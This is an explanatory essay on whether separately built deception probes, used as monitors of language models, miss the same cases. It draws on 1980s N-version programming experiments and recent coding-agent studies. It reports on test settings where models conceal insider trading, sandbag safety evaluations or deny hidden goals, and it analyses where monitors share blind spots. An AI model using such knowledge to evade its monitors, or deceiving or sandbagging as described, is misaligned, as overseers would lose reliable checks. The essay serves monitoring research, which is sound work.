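# Do independently built interpretability probes fail together or separately?

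## What a concept probe is and what a second one is meant to add

A concept probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal numbers as input and estimates whether some concept, such as deception, is present in the text the model is handling. Developers are interested in using probes as monitors because a model might produce a harmless-looking answer while its internal reasoning serves some other goal, and a monitor that receives only the answer would have little evidence of this. Probes also need very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the numbers they use. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less computation than a medium-sized language model running as the monitor.

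Probes take little compute to run, so it is natural to use several. If one team's deception probe misses a lie, another team's might catch it. That is less likely if the probes tend to miss the same lies, which they could do even though different people built them.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts with a list of numbers for each token and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list for one token at one layer. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta that several of the studies below use, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers.

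In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes something from the list and adds the result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the starting list plus the outputs of all the layers so far, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. So probes at layers 31 and 40 receive totals that share most of their terms.

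Fitting classifiers to these numbers predates the transformer. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the linear probe to study what each layer of a neural network contributes, and reported that the deeper the layer, the more easily a linear classifier could separate categories.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe scores an activation along a single direction. Write *h* for the activation and *w* for a list of weights of the same length. The score is

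s = w · h + b

that is, each number in *h* times its weight, all added up, plus a constant *b*. Everything the probe has learned is in *w* and *b*. If the builder wants a probability, the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a number between 0 and 1.

To find *w*, the builder collects texts in which the concept is present and texts in which it is absent, labels them 1 and 0, runs the model on all of them and saves the activations at a chosen layer. Logistic regression then picks the *w* and *b* that make the labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. Difference of means is simpler. The builder averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and subtracts:

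w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Logistic regression and difference of means can give different directions on the same data. Marks and Tegmark (2023) explain why in *The Geometry of Truth*. Suppose a model represents truth and an unrelated feature along directions that are not at right angles. Logistic regression will tilt its direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, while difference of means will not. In the paper's experiments on true and false statements, the two methods classified about equally well, but altering activations along the difference-of-means direction had more effect on the model's outputs.

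A response has many tokens and therefore many activations, so the builder also needs a rule for reducing them to one score. Averaging is common. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting "high-stakes" conversations, where a model's output could lead to serious harm. The rules included taking the highest-scoring token, using only the last token, and taking an average with weights the probe learns. Rules that used every token did best on this task, and using only the last token did consistently badly.

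### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

To turn scores into decisions, the builder sets a threshold, and the probe flags every response that scores above it. Its errors are either misses, where the concept is present but not flagged, or false alarms, where the concept is flagged but absent. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Builders usually set a probe's threshold by the rate of false alarms they can tolerate. They score a set of ordinary conversations and choose the value that only 1% of the scores exceed. A service with a million innocent conversations a day would still have 10,000 false alarms to review.

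Another measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Perfect ranking gives 1, chance gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the ranking is reversed. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on cases where the user expects falsehoods, so a true statement counts as the deceptive one. On ordinary true and false statements, the probe's AUROC was about 0.28, meaning it ranked a pair in the wrong order roughly 72% of the time.

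A probe can have a high AUROC but a poor catch rate. The probe design that McKenzie and colleagues preferred had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. But with false alarms held to 1% on the test datasets, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, while the best language-model monitor in the comparison caught 55%. AUROC weights every pair of cases equally, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few negative cases with the highest scores. Redundancy depends on what the probes miss at a given threshold, so AUROC alone cannot measure it.

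### Apollo Research's deception probe

In 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, published a probe that later teams have rebuilt many times. The paper, *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), takes its main training method from *Representation Engineering* (2023). The method uses pairs of instructions. One asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". After each instruction, the builder inserts the same factual statement as the model's reply. Because the replies are identical, any difference in the activations comes from the instruction. The builder then trains a logistic regression on these activations to predict which instruction the model received.

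The builder also cuts the statement short, at something like "The blue whale is the", so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the sentence is true. Two papers that followed Apollo's recipe did this differently. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) dropped the last five words of each statement and trained on the last five tokens of what remained. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) dropped the last five tokens and used all the others.

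Apollo tested its probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic settings, including one where the model conceals insider trading and one where it deliberately underperforms on safety evaluations. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to give a 1% false-alarm rate on chat unrelated to deception, the probe caught 95 to 99% of the deceptive responses.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues nonetheless judged that "current performance is insufficient as a robust defence against deception." One reason to agree is that the 1% figure applies only to unrelated chat. It does not measure how often the probe will flag honest answers in conversations that touch on lying or pretence. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe with Apollo's instructions on a smaller model, it flagged many harmless passages of fiction.

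The catch rate has also come down. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute could reproduce the published performance only by copying an apparent slip in the released code, which set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the ordinary responses. The method as described averages scores within each response first, then takes the percentile across responses. When they set the threshold that way, the catch rate on Apollo's roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The miss rate therefore rose from 4% to nearly 27% with no change to the probe's direction, which matters when multiplying miss rates together.

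Probes have since become larger and better. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts and trained their probes on up to about 153,000 of them. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that takes activations from six layers and many tokens at once. On a test of AI agents pursuing hidden side tasks, it reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read the agents' actions as text.

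### What three probes could add

Suppose an operator runs three deception probes, each of which misses 10% of deceptive responses, and treats a flag from any of them as an alarm. A deceptive response gets through only if all three probes miss it. If the probes fail independently, this happens for 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of deceptive responses. If they all miss the same responses, 10% get through, the same as with one probe.

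The general formula is

P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

Independence is the assumption that the second and third factors are still 10%. If B instead misses half of what A misses, and C misses 80% of what gets past both, the product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 4%, which is forty times the 0.1% expected under independence. Each probe could still miss 10% when tested alone, so three separate evaluations would not reveal the difference.

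A set of probes can catch more than it would if the probes missed things independently. If no response fell into the blind spots of all three probes, nothing would get past them. Natarajan and colleagues propose something similar, combining specialised probes that each target a different kind of deception, such as concealment or outright lying. The operator wants a second probe to catch what the first one misses, and independence is a convenient benchmark for that.

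Under this rule, independence increases false alarms. Three probes that each flag 1% of innocent responses will together flag about 3% if their false alarms are independent, but only 1% if the probes are identical. An operator might still gladly accept the extra false alarms in exchange for a hundredfold cut in misses, which is much of the appeal of defence in depth, the practice of stacking imperfect safeguards. But that cut depends entirely on the assumption that the probes' misses are independent.

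### Separate construction and independent failure

Two people building probes for the same concept can use different training text, labels, classifiers, layers, random seeds and monitored models. Some of these choices make more difference than others.

For probes of Apollo's type, the wording of the instructions seems to matter most. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, while varying the instruction pair, the factual statements, the tokens and the layer. The instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance. The layer explained 2.7%, the choice of statements 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B the instruction pair again explained about 71%. Two builders who both borrow Apollo's instructions and vary the rest have left the most influential choice untouched. (These percentages concern how well a probe performs overall.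 Two probes with the same AUROC may still miss different cases.)

Labels depend on what the builder counts as deception. Hollinsworth and colleagues count only statements the model believes to be false, which leaves out true but misleading answers. A builder with a broader definition would label some of the same transcripts differently, and the resulting probes would disagree partly because they detect different things.

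Changing the random seed makes little difference to simple probes. Difference of means involves no randomness once the data are fixed. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best solution, so different seeds should produce nearly the same probe. Larger probes are more sensitive to their starting weights, and McKenzie and colleagues trained each of their designs three times to measure the variation.

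A probe is specific to the model whose activations it was fitted to. Cooney and colleagues trained new probes for every model they studied, including each fine-tuned version of the same base model. A builder could instead pass the transcript to another model and probe that one, but the probe would then have access only to what is in the transcript. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two fine-tuned models that gave the same denial of a hidden goal, though only one was lying. Their probe used each model's own activations and told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995. A probe on an outside model would have had the same text in both cases.

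Differences like these don't establish that the probes will fail independently. Separate construction means that the builders did not communicate, and perhaps that they used different data, methods or layers. The probes fail independently if an error by one on a given case makes an error by the other on that case neither more nor less likely.

Building two probes independently does not guarantee that they fail independently, and it isn't required for that either. If two teams that have never heard of each other use the same public statements and published instructions, read the same tokens at the same layer of the same model, and take the difference of means, they will compute the same *w*. With the same threshold, their probes will miss exactly the same cases. A single team could deliberately build two probes with different weaknesses, so that their errors overlap very little. To support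 a claim of independent failure, someone has to run both probes on the same cases and compare what each one missed.

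## Programs written separately that failed on the same inputs

Software engineers made this comparison in the 1980s with programs instead of probes. A safety technique already used on aircraft and railways relied on the assumption that programs written by people who never spoke to each other would fail on different inputs, and two researchers tested that assumption.

### N-version programming

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and Liming Chen proposed N-version programming in the late 1970s. N teams each write a complete program from the same specification, without contact with one another. Every program then receives every input, and a voter passes on the majority output. If one of three programs contains a mistake, the other two outvote it.

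Suppose each of three programs fails on one input in a thousand. The vote goes wrong when at least two fail on the same input. If they fail independently, that happens on about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001 × 0.001). As with the three probes, the gain disappears if they all fail on the same inputs. Some supporters were so confident of independence that they thought each program would need less testing than usual, and one suggestion was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

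Some systems compare the outputs of two programs instead of taking a majority vote. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much. This is like treating a flag from either of two probes as an alarm.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a large experiment that tested statistically whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a Pascal program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combines the results to determine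 whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values, most of them intermediate results.

The researchers told the students not to discuss the work, and answered questions by email to avoid accidentally giving hints in conversation. The specification had caused problems in an earlier experiment elsewhere, so they rewrote it to remove the ambiguities. Each student received 15 worked examples for debugging. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. Each program got a different set of inputs, because a shared set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

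Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 values differed from the reference, or if it crashed. The programs were very reliable even by this strict standard. Six never failed, the worst failed on 9,656 inputs (just under 1%), and the average across all 27 was about 700 failures.

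The test of independence starts from these individual failure rates. Write p₁ to p₂₇ for the rates and n for the number of inputs. If the programs fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The remainder, P_more = 1 − P₀ − P₁, is the probability that two or more fail together. Over the whole experiment we would expect nP_more such inputs. If K is the number that actually occurred, then

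z = (K − nP_more) / √(nP_more(1 − P_more))

measures the gap in standard deviations. If the programs failed independently, z would exceed 2.33 only about 1% of the time.

With the published failure counts, the formulas predict about 127 inputs on which two or more programs fail (the published z corresponds to 126). The actual number was 1,255, and z was 100.51. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, also gives 127. It notes that the normal approximation behind z is poor for very small probabilities, but the gap here is too large for that to matter.

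The tenfold excess understates how far the programs were from independence, because K counts an input once however many programs fail on it. Two programs failed together on 551 inputs, three on 343, four on 242, five on 73, six on 32, seven on 12 and eight on 2. Three or more programs therefore failed on 704 inputs, while the expected number would be less than one if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

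Some individual pairs are even more striking. Program 8, written by a student in Virginia, failed on 323 of the million inputs, and program 20, written by a student across the country in Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures were independent, they would be expected to fail together on about 0.3 inputs. Program 20 failed on all 323 of the inputs where program 8 failed, so adding it as a backup for program 8 would not have helped. Other pairs were close to independent. Programs 6 and 22 failed together on 15 inputs, where chance predicts about 11.

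### The mistakes behind the failures

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults in the code and found that roughly half involved two or more programs. The shared faults they describe are mathematical mistakes.

One shared failure arose because four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the specification called for comparisons at limited precision. The cosine changes very slowly near 0 and 180 degrees, so two different angles can have cosines that are equal at that precision.

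Another shared mistake was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. A program can do this by calculating the angle at one of the points, which is 0 degrees if that point is at the end of the line and 180 if it is between the other two. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

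Programs with the same fault did not always fail together. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. A follow-up paper, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), found apparently different mistakes that also produced correlated failures, because certain special cases were difficult in several parts of the solution. Looking for common mistakes in the code would therefore have been a poor way to predict which programs failed together.

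All the common faults found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so they don't support the idea that students at one university had learned the same bad habits. Experience didn't help much. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, wrote a program with several faults that also appeared in others. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar."

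Part of the explanation may be that some inputs are harder than others for nearly everyone, so programs fail together even when their authors have no contact.

### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Nearly five years after first presenting their results, Knight and Leveson answered these objections one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

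Avizienis thought the experiment had measured only a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph objected that 200 acceptance tests were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, and said they had never claimed that their procedures would suffice for such software. The students had already tested their own programs, and the 200 cases only checked that each program was fit for the experiment. UCLA's own earlier experiments had also used students, and one of them had an average failure rate of 27%, compared with 0.07% in Knight and Leveson's experiment, though the UCLA inputs may have been chosen to be difficult.

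The critics also said that they had obtained different results. In a UCLA study of flight-control software, six teams wrote programs in six languages, and only one identical pair appeared among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. The reply was that this result counts faults in the code, while independence is a property of failures. The UCLA papers did not report how often the programs failed together, so they could not show that the programs failed independently. The reply seems right, because the cosine mistake and the work of Brilliant and colleagues showed that faults and failures are only loosely connected.

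The UCLA specification was 64 pages long, while Knight and Leveson's specification for the launch interceptor was about six. Avizienis and Lyu took the shorter length as a sign that the launch interceptor task left little room for different solutions. Knight and Leveson argued that the UCLA teams had fewer choices to make, because the UCLA specification also prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, while theirs stated only what the program had to do.

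Joseph objected to counting cases as failures when two programs out of three are wrong but give different wrong answers, because the voter then finds no majority and does not pass on a false result. For a system that must keep working, though, producing no answer is also a failure. The researchers also faced a related complaint, that they had compared all 241 outputs as a block, but they reported that voting on each output separately gave identical results.

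The best evidence against the critics was a second experiment. A NASA-led group that included Kelly collected 20 programs from four universities, using a method close to UCLA's, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. The group also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics were partly right about the development process. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) compared the NASA programs with a later experiment that had stricter rules for specification, communication and testing. Voting among three programs made the average failure rate about four times lower than a single program's in the NASA experiment and about 13 times lower in the later one, where better development had left fewer common faults.

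Bishop also points out, as the original critics did not, that the launch interceptor task can hide mistakes because it combines many conditions with "or". If a program gets one condition wrong, its output changes only when all the other conditions in that combination are false, since any true condition makes the "or" true. Every program receives the same input, so their mistakes are hidden or exposed at the same time. Two programs with unrelated internal errors could then fail together ten or even a hundred times as often as independence predicts. The task may therefore be close to a worst case, and its tenfold excess is not a safe estimate for other problems. But the NASA task, an inertial guidance calculation, had little scope for this masking, and its programs still failed together more often than independence predicts.

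Knight and Leveson concluded that independence did not hold for the program they studied, and that reliability predictions which assume it may be too optimistic. They thought the use of N-version programming should wait for more evidence where a safety-critical system relied on such a prediction. Much of the quarrel was over claims they had not made, including that N-version programming fails to improve reliability, that nobody should use it, and that their result would hold for every program.

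### Coding agents on the same task

Commissioning 27 programs was expensive, which is partly why only a few safety-critical industries used the technique. AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little human help, have made it cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 23 combinations of a model and an agent system, from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked each combination to write one program in each of Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case acceptance test. Most of the rejected attempts had produced no usable program or one that crashed immediately.

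The accepted programs were often perfect: 27 of the 48 got all one million inputs right. The other 21 did not fail independently. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, where independence predicts 115, for a z of 29.20. (By coincidence, 21 is also the number of programs that failed in 1986. Ron and colleagues give that number as 24, but the original table lists six programs without failures, which leaves 21.)

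The 21 programs with failures form 210 possible pairs, and in 121 of these, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Of those 121 pairs, 87 came from different agent systems and 81 were written in different languages. Someone seeking variety could therefore have picked a Rust program from one company's agent and a Python program from another's, and still had two programs that failed on the same inputs.

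Most of the overlap came from one geometric error. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. If the points form a triangle with an angle over 90 degrees, that circle is too big, because the smallest one has the longest side as its diameter and the third point inside it. These programs therefore sometimes reported that three points did not fit in a circle of a given size when they did.

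Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That fits a smaller group of failures, where the specification didn't say how to measure an angle and two reasonable methods disagreed at limited precision. It doesn't fit the circle mistake very well. The condition asks whether points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which is clear enough, but the agents got the mathematics wrong, much as the students had with the 180-degree case. Adding a warning to the specification might still help, but its writer would have to know about the mistake already. The Shape of Code post suggests more generally that a shared specification may cause shared mistakes, and its author knows of no published study that has tested this.

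The researchers tested whether voting helped by forming all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs. Single programs averaged 387 failures and groups of three averaged 131, with 68% of the groups having none. The researchers call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

The worst groups each failed on 419 inputs. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs and two others shared ten more. Voting in a group of three can't correct those 419 errors if at least two of its programs are among the 18. A program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, and a random group of three has a 31% chance of containing at least two of them. Using three programs instead of one therefore reduced the risk of these errors only slightly.

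Most of the fall from 387 to 131 came from one program. It failed on 10,469 inputs, which accounts for more than half the single-program average, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. Without that program, the averages are about 173 for single programs and 123 for groups of three. Voting corrected unusual mistakes well but did badly when many programs made the same one.

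Results from one specification may not hold for AI-written code in general. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs for 224 programming-contest problems, using twelve models, five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails F₁ of T tests and another fails F₂, they would be expected to share F₁F₂/T failures by chance. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of the pairs for a typical problem shared significantly more failures than that. On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size, about 72% did.

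Voting in this study captured 43% of the benefit it would have had if the programs had failed independently when three programs voted, and 44% when five did. The choice of model mattered most. Groups of three from a single model captured only 27%, against 44% for mixed groups. Changing the language had a smaller effect, and changing the prompt style had almost none. But the best pair of models was slightly less reliable (0.97) than the better of the two alone (0.98).

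Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, so the absolute scores are out of date. Stronger models had more distinctive failures than weaker ones, which might suggest that overlap will decline as models improve. But programs from the same strong model still failed together, especially on edge cases. Nogueira and colleagues also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that different patterns of failure could have the same cause. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, most of which came from the same flawed approach.

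### Dependent failures and useful redundancy

Redundancy can still be useful when programs don't fail independently. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that the practical choice is between building several ordinary programs and spending the same money on one very good one. Several programs are the better purchase if they fail together less often than the single program fails. Hatton concluded that they would, particularly where failure has serious consequences.

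Knight and Leveson's data support him, at least on the first half of the comparison. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that voting in threes reduced the average failure rate from about 700 in a million to about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Independence would have given roughly a 640-fold improvement, so an engineer who assumed it would have underestimated the failure rate by a factor of more than 30. Refusing to use three programs because their failures were correlated would still have meant giving up the 19-fold improvement.

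| | Knight and Leveson, 1986 | Ron and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with at least one failure | 21 | 21 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | about 127 | about 115 |
| z | 100.51 | 29.20 |
| Average failures per million, one program | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, voting in threes | about 37 | 131 |
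| Same, if failures were independent | about 1 | about 0.3 |

Voting helped the students' programs far more than the agents' programs, even though the students' programs did worse on the usual test of independence, with a larger excess of joint failures and a much larger z in the table. The value of z depends on how many inputs make two or more programs fail, not on how many programs fail on each input, so a test that rejects independence is a poor guide to how much protection voting still gives. In 1986 the shared failures were spread over many different combinations of programs, and no more than eight of the 27 programs failed on any one input. In 2026 fewer inputs caused shared failures, but the same 18 programs failed on nearly all of them.

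Hatton also argued that the advantage of using several programs would grow as programming improved. Littlewood and colleagues doubted this. They imitated better programming by removing the least reliable programs from the 1986 data one at a time. The benefit of voting in threes fluctuated, falling from 19-fold to sevenfold and later reaching 92-fold, with a broadly upward trend. In the NASA experiment, which simulated various sensor failures, the benefit ranged from about twofold to 64-fold and tended to be smaller under conditions where single programs were more reliable. Neither experiment was designed to test Hatton's claim, so comparing them can't settle it. The comparison does show that a gain measured on one set of programs is a poor predictor of the gain on another. Littlewood and colleagues concluded that finding out whether diversity is worth its cost requires measuring the dependence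 between programs in the particular system.

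## Why separate builders err on the same cases

There was already a mathematical reason to expect a result like Knight and Leveson's. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985), a NASA memorandum published a year before their experiment, showed that if some inputs are harder than others, separately written programs will on average fail together more often than independence predicts. This holds even if the programmers have never met, copied each other or read the same textbook.

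### The difficulty function

Eckhardt and Lee treat writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that might have been written. Many programmers could have taken the job, and each would have made somewhat different mistakes.

For any input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program drawn this way fails on x. Eckhardt and Lee called θ an intensity function, but later authors call it the difficulty function. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, illustrate it with four possible programs, which have probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 of being written. On one of the inputs, only the second and third programs fail, so its difficulty is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. θ depends on how people build the programs as well as on the input, because a different way of developing software would change those four probabilities.

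Inputs also arrive at random, and E[…] denotes an average over them, weighted by how often each one occurs. The failure rate of a single program, averaged over the programs that might have been written, is then E[θ].

Now draw two programs independently. On a given input x, each fails with probability θ(x), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs gives

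P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the value expected under independence. Var(θ), the variance of the difficulty, measures how much difficulty differs from one input to another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one set of conditions and 60% under another. Someone picks the conditions at random and then tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time (half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36) rather than 25%. Neither coin affects the other, and the extra percentage point arises because both are tossed under the same conditions.

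Rare failures can still be correlated. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no failures in any program, and the hardest inputs cause one program in ten to fail. A single program fails on about 200 inputs in a million. By the formula above, two programs fail together on about six in a million, roughly 145 times the rate expected if they failed independently. With majority voting, five programs would be enough to get the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but under the model it takes seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the difficulties in this example because nobody had data from which to estimate them.

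### A worked example with probes

The same calculation works for deception probes. The inputs are now deceptive responses, and θ(x) is the probability that a probe drawn from those that might have been built misses response x.

Suppose 90% of deceptive responses are easy, with θ = 0.02, and the other 10% are hard, with θ = 0.82. Each probe misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of them, like the operator's three probes at the start. Two probes both miss

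0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%

and three all miss 0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ = 5.5%.

| Number of probes | All miss, if independent | All miss, in this example | Share of the remaining misses that the last probe catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.8% | 32% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.5% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.4% | 18% |

The last column shows why adding probes has limited benefit. Only 10% of deceptive responses are hard, but 82% of the ones that the first probe misses are hard. The second probe therefore misses 68% of the responses that the first one missed, although it misses only 10% of deceptive responses overall. A response that two probes have missed is almost certainly hard (99.5%), and each further probe has about an 18% chance of catching it.

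If every response had θ = 0.1, the variance would be zero and the probes' miss rates would multiply. If every builder instead produced the same probe, θ would always be 0 or 1, so θ² would equal θ and two probes together would miss as many responses as one.

### Where the argument for independence breaks

For probes, the argument from separate construction to independent failure goes like this:

1. The two builders have no influence on each other.
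2. If so, then on any particular response, a miss by one probe does not change the other probe's chance of missing.
3. Every response is equally hard.
4. Therefore, over responses in general, a miss by one probe does not change the other's chance of missing, and the miss rates multiply.

This argument depends on the premise that every response is equally hard, which people who make the argument tend to leave out. Eckhardt and Lee say that anyone who multiplies failure rates implicitly assumes this premise. They also say that independence in their own model "refers only to the selection process".

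In the worked example, the other premises are true. Each probe has an 82% chance of missing a hard response and a 2% chance of missing an easy one, whether or not the other probe misses it. The dependence appears only when hard and easy responses are mixed. An operator can't avoid mixing them, because nobody knows in advance which responses are deceptive, let alone which deceptive ones are hard.

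The premise that a miss by one probe tells us nothing about the other on a particular response can also fail. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does ‘Diversity’ in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, worked out what happens then. They don't count a shared education as a violation. Developers who attended similar schools may have the same blind spots, but that simply makes θ high on some inputs. The trouble comes from shared events that could have turned out differently. Suppose a manager sends both teams the same correction to the specification, and it happens to be misleading. Both teams are now more likely to fail on the inputs it concerns. Writing θA and θB for the two teams' difficulty functions,

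P(both fail on x) = θA(x) × θB(x) + Cov(θA(x), θB(x))

where the covariance is taken over the ways the shared event might have gone. If the two teams work in statistically identical ways, this covariance is a variance, so it can only add to the joint failures. For teams like that, complete separation is the most favourable assumption available, and Eckhardt and Lee had already shown that it isn't enough.

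### Methods with different hard cases

Eckhardt and Lee's two builders draw from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed them to use different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The formula becomes

P(both miss) = E[θA θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if responses that are hard for method A tend to be hard for method B too. It is negative if A's hard responses tend to be easy for B, in which case the two probes fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

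Take the same numbers as before, but let each method's hard 10% be easy for the other. Now 80% of responses are easy for both methods, 10% are hard only for A, and 10% are hard only for B. Each probe still misses 10%, but they both miss only

0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.82 = 0.36%

This is about a third of the independent figure, but a small overlap is enough to remove the advantage. If a tenth of A's hard responses are also hard for B, joint misses rise to 1%, the same as under independence. If half of them are, joint misses reach 3.6%.

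Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation from Knight and Leveson's data and found it positive. They found a negative correlation in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues called that case rather contrived and saw no way to justify assuming negative correlation in a real application.

Bishop describes some natural examples from programs for a nuclear reactor protection system. One program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two never failed together. This kind of difference can't reduce joint misses between probes, because a probe that misses always gives the same wrong answer, which is no flag.

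Two monitors that work very differently do seem to be able to fail almost independently. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested safeguards that check an AI agent's proposed actions before they run, including language models acting as judges and a set of 174 fixed pattern-matching rules. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions that should have been blocked. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges missed the same action in only 1.3% of cases, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. These safeguards are external classifiers rather than probes, and nobody was adapting attacks to get past them. Still, we would expect this pattern if language models tend to misjudge the same actions as each other while pattern-matching rules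 miss different ones.

Difficulty may not fully explain the shared errors. Yang estimated that it accounts for between 31.8% and 61.8% of the dependence between judges, depending on how one measures difficulty and defines a miss. For defences against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) puts the share at 71% or 83%, depending on the estimator.

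### Leaving diversity to chance or choosing it

Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014), in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk*, call diversity "unforced" when builders work separately and "forced" when someone requires them to use different methods. With unforced diversity, both builders draw from the same population, so Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies and the average pair fails together at least as often as it would if failures were independent. Only forced diversity makes a negative covariance possible.

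The required difference has to affect which cases each team gets wrong. Using different programming languages may not be enough, since many of the coding agents' programs failed on identical inputs even when they were written in different languages. Littlewood and colleagues suggest looking for a second method that is as good as the first on average but strongest on the cases where the first is weak. They admit that developers seldom know their methods well enough to do this. Even when developers know which mistakes a method encourages, they may not know how often those mistakes will cause failures in use.

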